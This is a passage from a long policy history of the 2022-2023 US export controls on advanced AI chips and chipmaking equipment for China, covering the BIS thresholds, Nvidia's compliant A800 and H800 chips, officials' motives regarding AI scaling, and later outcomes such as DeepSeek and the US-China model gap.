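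The NSC could not issue an export rule itself, so Chhabra had to get the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to cooperate. BIS, which is part of Commerce, had to write the text. A former Commerce official said Chhabra's team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go."

Biden told his staff to be "surgical" and keep the controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan called the compromise "small yard, high fence," meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies.

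Estevez says officials went through a checklist before imposing any major control. They asked what they were trying to achieve, whether the control was likely to achieve it, whether they could enforce it, how it would affect American industry, whether they needed allies, and how China might retaliate. They also considered the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips. Estevez rejected it because he thought Chinese companies would use foreign technology only until they had learned to make it themselves, and would then undercut everyone else.

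Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. The plan had already influenced policy toward Russia, which was massing troops on Ukraine's border. Two people familiar with the matter said Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. When Russia invaded Ukraine two months later, the administration used the foreign direct product rule against Russia almost immediately.

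### The letters of August 2022

Officials hoped the Netherlands and Japan would adopt similar controls, but those talks moved slowly. Meanwhile Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip yet, and the White House wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

On August 2, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls, but that they were already well under way and were not a direct response.

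BIS started with letters to individual companies. In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports because someone might divert them to a military use. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter September 2022* (2022) notes that BIS rarely uses such letters. They are quick because BIS does not have to publish a regulation first.

Nvidia received its letter on August 26 and disclosed it to investors a few days later. It immediately needed a license to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, according to the filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). About $400 million of sales to China that quarter were at risk. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reports that the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in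 both peak performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips.

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, expected to stop selling its MI250 chip to China but not the older MI100. Axios' *U.S. restricts chip sales to China* (2022) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 6.6 percent after hours and AMD's 3.7 percent.

Critics objected, much as Matheny had in 2019, that chip controls would hand customers and revenue to Chinese chip companies. Allen thought their reasoning was sound but showed only that the policy was incomplete. Controls on chips alone made little sense, so he and other observers expected the administration to restrict chipmaking too.

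### The end of the "sliding scale"

On September 16, Sullivan spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor to the AI commission. He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale," trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

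Eighteen months earlier, the commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Under a sliding scale, officials relax the limit as technology improves, so China can buy better chips each year but stays about as far behind. If they keep the limit fixed, the gap grows as American chips improve.

At an online event on September 30, transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Chhabra said that a public rule usually follows letters like Nvidia's and that he would be able to say more "relatively soon." He also said he had spoken by phone with an important ally that morning. The rule came out a week later, before the Netherlands or Japan had agreed to anything. Estevez said that month that the United States was willing to go alone "as a down payment" while the talks continued.

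BIS put the controls into effect without first asking for public comments. The limits on chipmaking equipment applied from October 7, those on American workers from October 12, and those on chips and supercomputers from October 21.

### Which chips needed a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) used two measurements to decide which chips were too advanced to sell to China without a license. The first was a processing score:

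score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and chips can use more bits to represent a number more precisely. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either number of trillions by the number of bits gives 4,992, so a company cannot change a chip's score by advertising a different kind of operation.

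The second measurement was how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, counting traffic in both directions. A chip needed a license only if it scored at least 4,800 and could transfer at least 600 gigabytes a second. BIS used the highest speeds that the manufacturer advertised, except that it ignored the doubled figure Nvidia also quotes for calculations in which the chip can skip many of the zeros.

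Here is how five Nvidia chips compare, including two that the company designed for China after the rule came out:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Processing score | Transfer speed (gigabytes per second) | Reached both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| A800 (2022) | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
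| H800 (2023) | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

The V100, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, was well below both limits. The A100 was 4 percent above the processing limit and exactly at the transfer limit. This was almost certainly deliberate, since the August letter had already used the A100 as its benchmark for future chips.

The A800, which Nvidia introduced in November 2022, was an A100 with slower connections to other chips. It could do just as many calculations, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a license because the rule covered only chips that met two thresholds, and the A800's connections were too slow to meet one of them. The H800's processing score was more than three times BIS's threshold, but Nvidia could sell it without a license for the same reason.

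BIS would review license applications for chips that reached both limits under a "presumption of denial," so the license requirement was close to a ban. Allen pointed out that it applied even to an American company with a data center in China. BIS still expected the whole rule to bring about 1,700 additional applications a year, about 1,600 of them for advanced chips and the products containing them.

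The restriction applied to new shipments. Chinese companies could keep the A100s they already owned, and suppliers could still repair them and update their software. The rule also did not stop a Chinese company from renting A100s in a data center outside China.

### Why transfer speed matters

To train GPT-3, developers have to store several other numbers alongside each parameter. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, the total is 2.8 terabytes. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers would need at least 35 of them just to hold the model during training.

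They therefore split the model among many chips, which constantly exchange results. They also run several copies of the model on different pieces of text. The copies must combine what they have learned before taking the next step. If the connections are slow, expensive chips sit idle much of the time.

A video game, by contrast, usually runs on a single chip. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that went on sale days after the rule came out, had a processing score of about 5,285, higher than the A100's. But it had no fast connection to other chips, so exporting it did not require a license. The transfer test let BIS restrict the chips that go into large AI clusters without restricting game consoles and home computers.

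The test would have worked better if a chip just below the limit were much worse for training. A rough calculation suggests that it was only a little worse. Suppose developers split each layer of GPT-3 among eight chips. To train on one passage of 2,048 tokens, each chip would do about 2.8 trillion operations per layer and send about 0.35 gigabytes to the others. The advertised transfer speed counts traffic both ways, so an A100 can send 300 gigabytes a second and an A800 can send 200:

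A100: 2.8 / 312 + 0.35 / 300 ≈ 10.1 milliseconds

A800: 2.8 / 312 + 0.35 / 200 ≈ 10.7 milliseconds

The A800 takes about 6 percent longer than the A100. The calculation assumes that both chips run at full speed and never send data while they are calculating, neither of which is quite true. The A800 would be at a greater disadvantage with models that require more communication than GPT-3. But the fast links that Nvidia slowed down mostly connect chips inside the same server. Servers exchange data over a separate, much slower network, which the A800 could use just as well as the A100.

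### How long would GPT-3 take on permitted chips?

Suppose, then, that a Chinese developer could get only V100s. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. If 1,000 chips run at 40 percent of their advertised speed, the times are:

V100: 3.14 × 10^23 / (1,000 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 6.3 million seconds ≈ 73 days

A100: 3.14 × 10^23 / (1,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

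The V100s would take two and a half times as long. A developer could use 2,500 of them to finish in 29 days, but would have to buy, house and connect many more chips. The V100s would also use nearly twice as much electricity, about 520 megawatt-hours compared with 280. Older chips often run further below their advertised speed, and at 25 percent of that speed the V100s would need 116 days.

These are serious disadvantages, but a large company or a government could put up with them. On October 27, Sheehan (2022) wrote in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rule would largely deprive China of the computing power it needed to train AI "at scale." That claim was too strong for a model the size of GPT-3, even before Nvidia introduced the A800.

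It is more plausible for later models, because the limit stayed fixed while the best chips improved. A thousand H100s could do the same training run in about nine days, eight times as fast as the V100s. Finishing a run 100 times as large as GPT-3's in three months would take about 10,000 H100s or about 80,000 V100s, and connecting that many V100s would be a hard engineering problem in itself.

### The supercomputer limit

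BIS also required a license for many less advanced chips if the seller knew they would be used in a supercomputer in China, so a Chinese company could not simply buy as many of these chips as it liked and put them in one building. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could in theory perform at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 64 feet by 65 with a 10-foot ceiling.

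By this definition, a supercomputer needs nearly 13,000 V100s or a little over 5,000 A800s. The clusters of 1,000 chips in the training example are far too small. A cluster of 5,000 A800s would also fall just under the limit, and it could in principle have trained GPT-3 in about six days.

This part of the rule was hard to enforce because a seller might not know what a customer was building, and a customer could spread the same chips through a larger space. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably broken the supercomputer restrictions with their AI training systems, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story on Fidelity's site.

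### Chip factories and the people who work in them

The controls on chipmaking were the missing half that Allen had been waiting for. BIS listed some advanced tools that needed a license for any customer in China, including machines that deposit very thin layers of metal. It then added a much broader restriction on factories in China that made any of these:

- processors and other logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with transistors that are not flat
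- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nanometers or below
- NAND flash, which stores data long term, with 128 or more layers

If a supplier knew its product would help make chips at such a factory, it needed a license for anything covered by American export law, even ordinary items. If it did not know what the factory made, it still needed a license for many kinds of chipmaking equipment and materials. BIS also restricted the parts Chinese toolmakers would need to build replacements for this equipment.

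The administration now wanted to do more than slow China's progress. Allen wrote that by cutting off older equipment as well, it was trying to shut down SMIC's 14-nanometer production line and the most advanced factories of the memory maker YMTC. American toolmakers often keep staff at a customer's factory to fix problems, so losing their help could hurt a production line that already had all its machines. Chinese companies had expected such restrictions and had been buying far more equipment than they immediately needed.

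BIS would consider applications from factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies case by case, instead of presuming denial. Chhabra had said at Brookings that he had to work out closely with allies how to treat multinational companies, as opposed to Chinese ones. Until April 2023, BIS also let foreign companies keep assembling and testing advanced chips in China for customers elsewhere.

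The limits on "U.S. persons" covered American companies, as well as American citizens and permanent residents wherever they lived. These people and companies now needed a license to help these Chinese factories make advanced chips, even with products that American export law did not otherwise cover. For example, an American engineer needed a license to repair a Japanese machine at one of these factories, even if the machine contained no American technology.

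A 2018 law let BIS control such work if it might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Earlier restrictions had generally applied only when the American doing the work knew about a prohibited use. BIS argued that this was hard to know because China deliberately mixed its civilian and military industries, so BIS required Americans to get a license in advance.

American toolmakers complained that foreign rivals would take their business. This was a real danger unless the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports, and in January 2023 both agreed to introduce their own controls. The three governments still disagreed about which tools to restrict and whether their citizens could service machines in China, and the American rules remained stricter.

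### Chips made outside the United States

To control chips from foreign factories such as TSMC's, BIS used the foreign direct product rule in three ways.

The rule covered advanced chips going to China, wherever they were made. A Taiwanese factory that used the specified American software or tools would need a license to make a chip above both limits for a Chinese customer. According to Allen, every advanced chip factory in the world depended on American technology. A Chinese designer that had used American design software might even need an American license to send its own design abroad for production.

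BIS applied the same principle to foreign-made parts for Chinese supercomputers, and to a much wider range of foreign products for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. These included the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centers, and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Allen thought the 28 would be unable to have any chips made abroad, including less advanced ones.

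The rule used the same method that the Commerce Department had used against Huawei and its affiliates in 2020, but applied it to a whole class of chips for all of China. A new company unknown in Washington would therefore face the same limit as a famous one. The rule also went further than Khan and Flynn had recommended in 2020, when they wanted democracies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use.

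### How the 2023 revision closed the gap

Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips fully complied with the 2022 rule, and Chinese companies could buy them for a year. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at BIS, told The Wire China that deciding where to draw the line was "a fraught process" because the information kept changing.

The best-documented disagreement between the Commerce Department and the White House dates from this period. One person told The Wire China that Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the other three departments rejected the idea. Raimondo supported other parts of the revision, including restrictions on the foreign operations of Chinese companies.

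In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-speed test. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a license, including the A800, the H800 and even the RTX 4090.

This created a new problem, because a company might divide a powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below 4,800. BIS therefore also looked at performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip that scored only 1,600 needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters:

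4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04

Half an A100 would score only 2,496, but it would also have half the area. Its density would still be 6.04, so it would need a license too.

BIS added a lower tier for less powerful data-center chips, many of which scored between 2,400 and 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Because BIS no longer limited transfer speed, Nvidia gave the H20 connections as fast as the H100's.

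## Was the chip rule aimed at large AI models or at weapons programs?

When BIS issued the chip rule in October 2022, it justified it mainly by citing China's weapons programs and surveillance. Several people behind the rule have since said they were also thinking about large AI models, which they expected to keep improving with more computing power. The two explanations are compatible, but nearly all the testimony about large models dates from after ChatGPT.

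### What officials said in 2022

In its announcement, BIS said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build modern weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to commit human rights abuses. The rule's examples include nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, radar jamming and AI surveillance. AI was therefore prominent in BIS's case as a tool for China's armed forces and police, but BIS did not argue that larger models would keep getting better.

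Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had also talked about military power three weeks earlier. In the speech where he called for as large a lead as possible, he said export controls could penalize adversaries and over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities," a line quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). He was drawing on the recent controls against Russia.

The worry about weapons had a concrete basis. In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that a Chinese military research center was using a supercomputer to simulate the heat and drag on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Phytium, a Chinese company, had designed the computer's chips with American software, and TSMC had made them in Taiwan. Within days the Commerce Department put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organizations on the Entity List.

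This shows officials were acting on the weapons argument well before the rule. But the case does not explain the best-known part of the rule, the ban on Nvidia's A100, because Phytium's chips were general-purpose processors that scored far below the new limit. The rule's sections on supercomputers and blacklisted organizations addressed cases like Phytium's much more directly.

Officials also had practical reasons to emphasize weapons in public. Part of their legal authority concerned weapons of mass destruction, and they needed allies to adopt similar controls. It was probably easier to persuade the Japanese and Dutch governments by pointing to a nuclear weapons laboratory than to a trend in language models' prediction errors. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, says in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that Japan acted mainly to keep China from developing AI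 for military use.

Some outsiders immediately saw the rule as an attempt to slow Chinese AI. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Greg Allen's analysis for CSIS, came out four days after the rule and seven weeks before ChatGPT, so his reading was not a product of hindsight. But he was writing from outside the government about the rule's likely effects, which are imperfect evidence of what officials intended.

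### What the technical limits suggest

The rule's limit on chips with fast connections could serve either purpose. To simulate a missile in flight, engineers divide the air around it into millions of small cells and assign each chip a region. After every step of simulated time, chips with neighboring regions exchange the pressure and temperature at their borders. Slow connections delay this work, as they do the training of a large neural network.

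The connection test counts against the idea that BIS mainly wanted to stop narrow military software, such as a program that finds trucks in drone video. A developer can train that kind of software on a few chips, and the rule let China keep buying powerful gaming graphics cards.

The arithmetic is more revealing. Engineers usually run physics simulations with 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better, so developers train them largely with 16-bit numbers. BIS's processing score used whichever format gave the highest result. Here is what the two formats give for the three chips at issue in the letters of August 2022:

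| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 16-bit score | Trillion 64-bit operations per second | 64-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 19.5 | 1,248 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 67 | 4,288 |
| AMD MI250 | 362 | 5,792 | 90.5 | 5,792 |

BIS's older controls on computers used a score based on 64-bit calculations. If BIS had counted only 64-bit operations in the chip rule, both Nvidia chips would have stayed under the limit of 4,800. Instead, it wrote a new measure for chips that fully counted the arithmetic that neural networks use. It set the supercomputer limits in 64-bit and 32-bit operations, which suit simulations.

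BIS seems to have written the chip limit mostly for AI and the supercomputer limit mostly for simulation. The combination of 16-bit arithmetic and fast connections suggests a more specific concern with large neural networks. But the Chinese military might want large networks too, so that combination cannot show whether the drafters expected the scaling trend to continue.

### What officials have said since leaving office

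Sullivan gave The Wire China the most direct account in March 2026. He said that even before ChatGPT, "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything," and that computing power was central to an advantage in AI. He gave this as the reason for his September 2022 remark about the size of the American lead.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the White House, described more doubt. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he said the administration had a theory that the scaling laws would hold. He said some colleagues were "100% convinced," while others thought it a strong possibility but no guarantee, and he thought he might belong to the second group. His admission is more believable because his host had just praised the team's foresight, and it would have been easier to say that everyone was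 sure.

Ben Buchanan, whom the scaling law and GPT-3 had persuaded in 2020, told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies." Officials justified the controls by talking about nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and he insists that everything they said was true. That is a defense of the policy as sensible, but officials could have had a good public justification for it while caring more about something else.

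Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, sounded more like the Pentagon weapons buyer he used to be. He told The Wire China in 2026 that the aim was to slow China's development of AI for military applications, such as autonomy, logistics and faster command. "We never put U.S. forces into a fair fight," he said, and he compared having the best chips to having better radar. This reasoning doesn't require a forecast about large models, because leaving a potential enemy with worse computers is reason enough for the rule.

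The most detailed history of the internal debate is Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia's report for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. They write that the NSC's technology staff assumed an "exponential correlation" between computing power and AI capabilities over time. On this view, a small early restriction would have large effects later. The Pentagon was more worried that China's military was catching up. The State and Energy Departments also favored strong controls, while Treasury officials doubted that the United States could slow China down for long.

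"Exponential" is a stronger claim than the 2020 scaling law supports, since under that law ten times the compute cut a model's loss by only 11 percent. AI could still improve quickly if companies kept multiplying the compute they used, and the officials may have meant that. But that prediction also depended on a forecast of spending, which was less certain than the scaling law's forecast.

The departments could support the same rule for different reasons, so the view of Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, is hard to accept without qualification. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025), he wrote that officials had been closely following the scaling laws and that the October 2022 controls reflected this. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (Brookings, 2026) quotes him as calling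 the NSC's conclusion about chips and AI progress "the real cause" of the controls.

Miller's explanation is probably right for the AI chips, but it fits the other half of the rule, on chipmaking equipment, less well. The Trump administration had begun restricting that equipment in 2018, before anyone had published a scaling law for large language models, and Biden's staff started with equipment and added AI chips later.

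### Was AGI on their minds?

Former officials have told Wired that the chip rule was aimed at large AI models. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical article in The Cairo Review, also links the 2022 controls to a fear that China would reach AGI first. Chivvis and Hsia go further, writing that Biden officials saw technology restrictions as an essential tool for winning "the race to artificial general intelligence."

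That last claim has weak support, because its note doesn't show which official said it or when. Most of the surrounding claims about officials' views cite dated interviews. The note for this one gives the title of a White House summary of Biden's November 2022 meeting with Xi Jinping, but links to a McKinsey page that explains what AGI is.

Someone on the technology staff had probably thought about AGI, since some of them followed OpenAI's work closely and had informal contacts at the leading AI companies. But that doesn't show that the chip rule was based on it. In *Jake Sullivan*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Sullivan complained that people designing AI strategy had not worked out how confident they were that AGI was close. If they hadn't done so by 2025, the government probably did not have a settled view in 2022.

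### How much to discount for hindsight

McGuire's podcast host, Sebastian Mallaby, had written a long essay supporting the controls, but he had to ask whether they came before or after ChatGPT and admitted that he had misremembered. If an informed supporter can misremember the order of events within four years, the participants' memories of how confident they were may also be unreliable.

In 2025 and 2026, these former officials were also arguing against President Trump's decisions to let Nvidia sell better chips to China, and the more chips matter to advanced AI, the stronger their case. Chivvis and Hsia warn that their interviews may include some "self-aggrandizements."

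There are also fewer witnesses than it seems. Chivvis and Hsia's statements about the exponential assumption and the start of the curve both rely on a single interview, held on September 3, 2025, with an unnamed former White House official. They thank Sullivan, McGuire and Tarun Chhabra in their acknowledgments. Some of their anonymous sources may therefore be people who have also told the story publicly, in which case the report does not independently confirm those public accounts.

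What these people wrote before they joined the government helps show whether they had large AI models in mind. Buchanan's 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay clearly shows that he did. The papers that Saif Khan and Chhabra co-wrote that year are weaker evidence, because they justified controls on ordinary security grounds and aimed to keep China dependent on imported chips, not to cut it off.

McGuire's views are harder to determine. He led research for the AI commission, whose final report cited GPT-3 without discussing the scaling law. Fifteen commissioners had to agree on that report, so it may reflect little of his own thinking. Still, it is not evidence that he was already confident about scaling in March 2021.

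The best evidence would be an internal strategy paper that Chivvis and Hsia learned about from an interview. They report that the NSC's technology staff settled on their approach in this paper, and that the cabinet-level Principals Committee approved it by the summer of 2021. If the government releases it, historians can check whether it discusses training compute or only Chinese weapons.

For now, the most likely account is that a few White House officials saw large AI models as the main reason to restrict AI chips, though some were more confident than others that scaling would continue. They won over colleagues who cared more about China's military. The public reasons were sincere, and they were also the ones the most people could agree on.

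### When was the Situation Room exercise?

Sullivan gathered officials from several agencies in the White House Situation Room in 2022 to play out an AI race between the United States and China, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (January 2026). The Verge reports that the scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. If officials were planning for AGI before they issued the chip rule, that would be important evidence about their motives.

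However, the date appears in the reporter's introduction, and Sullivan does not give one in the published interview. The reporter asks him only about a simulation "during your time in the White House," which Sullivan had mentioned to Time magazine in 2025.

His answer suggests a later date. He says the players assumed "continuity of the export control policy" and never considered that the United States might roll its controls back, which makes the most sense if the controls already existed. The exercise could have taken place in the last weeks of 2022, after the rule, or in a later year. Someone may also have confused two events, because Sullivan, when discussing the fall of 2022, told ChinaTalk about other Situation Room exercises on Russia's possible use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

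The details and results are classified. Even if the date is right, officials run exercises on many events they consider unlikely, so including AGI would show only that they thought it was worth a little planning.

### Did the rule pay off either way?

McGuire says he and his colleagues had different degrees of confidence but agreed that the return on the policy was "very positive, no matter what." He explained that the controls were obviously good if AI chips turned out to matter a lot. The conversation moved on before he described the other case, in which scaling stopped and large models disappointed.

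His former colleagues argued that even with no further progress in AI, the controls would make it harder for China to simulate weapons, break codes and run the military software it already had. It is unclear whether those benefits alone would outweigh the drawbacks.

Let *p* be the probability that scaling holds, *B* the benefit of the rule if it does, *b* the smaller benefit if it does not, and *C* the cost. The rule is a good bet if:

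*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *C*

McGuire's claim is much stronger. For the rule to be worthwhile whether or not scaling works, *b* alone has to be greater than *C*. Suppose the cost is 10, the benefit with scaling is 100 and the benefit without it is 4. The rule would then be a good bet for anyone who gave scaling more than about a 6 percent chance, but its cost would exceed its benefit if scaling failed. In this example, an official who thought scaling was a strong possibility had an excellent reason to support the rule, though not the reason McGuire gave.

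Brookings argues that strict controls make sense if superintelligence is near. Otherwise, it argues in effect, they do more harm than good, because they shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese competitors. This argument leaves out models that fall far short of superintelligence but could still greatly help hackers or military planners. McGuire says his team had such models in mind.

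**Lost sales.** China provided 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 and 13 percent in 2024, according to The Wire China. Nvidia's sales there almost tripled, but its sales elsewhere grew much faster. Suppose China would otherwise have kept its 21 percent share. For every $87 that Nvidia earned elsewhere in 2024, it would then have earned about $23 in China instead of $13:

87 × 0.21 / 0.79 ≈ 23

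Nvidia's total revenue would have been about 10 percent higher. The real loss was probably smaller, since the company could sell many of those chips to other buyers.

Sullivan told The Verge that Nvidia had warned in 2022 of losing a lot of money. He recalled that the company was worth less than $400 billion then and several trillion dollars three years later. He is right that the controls did not ruin Nvidia, but scaling continued during those years and demand for AI chips was high. If large models had disappointed, no boom would have replaced the Chinese customers, and the same controls would have hurt Nvidia much more.

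China retaliated by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics. Sullivan said in 2025 that officials had considered the risk of retaliation beforehand and had kept the controls narrow partly to discourage a harsher response. In March 2026, he called China's response "quite manageable."

China later imposed much more damaging restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals that go into magnets, motors and weapons. Estevez blames Trump's tariffs for those restrictions and points out that China could have responded that way in 2022. He concedes that the Chinese learned about chokepoints by watching the United States. Sullivan admits that the administration knew about the rare earths problem and did not fix it fast enough. The rule thus carried a serious risk, even though China did not respond this way at first.

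Treasury officials had warned that a cutoff would push China to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says that China did increase its subsidized development efforts, and that it could eventually produce technology better than today's best. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, the share of China's AI chips made domestically rose from under 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025.

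A country's share of its own market rises automatically when foreign sellers have to leave, so that figure doesn't show that the Chinese chips are as good or that there are enough of them. Estevez also argues that China would have pursued independence anyway, a goal it had announced in its Made in China 2025 plan seven years before the rule. This is a good answer about China's intentions but a less convincing one about its speed, since Chinese companies that could buy the best Nvidia chips had less reason to put up with local ones.

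Chinese self-reliance in chips would also hurt the United States in both of McGuire's cases. If scaling holds, Chinese chips will eventually reduce the advantage the rule was meant to protect. If it doesn't, American chipmakers will still face a subsidized competitor, and the United States will have given up some of its influence over China to slow a technology that mattered less than expected.

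## Did the early judgment about computing power prove right?

The officials who restricted AI chips in 2022 relied on three claims: that models would keep improving with more compute, that the country with the most compute would lead, and that cutting off chips would hold China back. As of the end of 2026, the first claim looks right. The United States does lead, but by less than its advantage in compute would suggest. The effect of the chip controls is harder to judge, partly because Washington kept changing what China could buy.

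### Did models keep improving?

GPT-3 scored 44 percent on the multiple-choice exam where Gopher scored 60. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 86. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 60 times GPT-3's. OpenAI's engineers had predicted GPT-4's loss using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much compute.

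Progress continued after that. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a standard software-repair test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. By December 2026 people in Washington were arguing about what would happen once models could build their own successors without human help. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note on chip policy, judged that models could not yet do this but might be able to soon.

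The 2020 advice on how to use compute held up less well. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In March 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. Its Chinchilla model used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and scored 67.5 percent on the exam.

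Developers later got large gains from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that software could check. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. Making models bigger helped less. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, solved 37 percent of the problems in the same competition, while o3-mini, a much smaller OpenAI model trained to reason, solved 87 percent.

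This is a problem for anyone who took scaling to mean only larger models, but reinforcement learning also uses compute. OpenAI said it put ten times as much compute into this training for its o3 model as for its predecessor, and that performance kept improving.

Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which means that a fixed amount of compute went further each year by a factor of:

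2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The two estimates cover different periods, but they suggest that better methods may have contributed nearly as much as more hardware. The effects of methods and hardware are hard to separate completely because researchers need computers to test new methods.

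### What DeepSeek showed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explained that some people took R1 as proof that a developer no longer needed enormous amounts of advanced hardware to compete, which would have undermined the chip controls.

DeepSeek had certainly been efficient. R1 was built on a model called V3, which used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

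6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about ten times GPT-3's compute but about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. It based this figure on an assumed rental price for the chips and left out earlier experiments, so the figure is a poor guide to what the company had spent to get that far.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its work showed that the rule's original limit on transfer speed was a poor way to stop a skilled team, but not that a Chinese company could manage without American chips.

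R1 also made the shortage of chips more visible. A 200-token answer from GPT-3 took about 70 trillion FLOP. R1 uses only about 74 billion FLOP per token, but it may write 10,000 tokens while working through a hard problem, for a total of 740 trillion. DeepSeek had to restrict access for paying developers after the release, and AI Frontiers presumed it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money was not the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

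SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek's next model was delayed because the company tried to train it on Huawei chips. A good explanation for this mixed picture, from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that export controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A determined company can find 2,000 chips, but it is much harder to find enough for several competing laboratories, all their failed experiments and millions of users.

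### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models several months behind American ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee that they trailed by "several months or more," with American models ahead in mathematics, coding and long autonomous tasks. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

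Other analysts see no real gap in AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China "at parity" with the United States and its allies in models, but rated the allies dominant in chips and cloud computing. A model can match its rivals on well-known tests and still do worse on long, unfamiliar work, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Some of China's progress may also come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says its Chinese rivals are closing the gap by doing this without permission, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. But if the explanation is right, a country can get some of the benefits of a huge training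 run without owning the computers that performed it.

### Comparing the largest data centers

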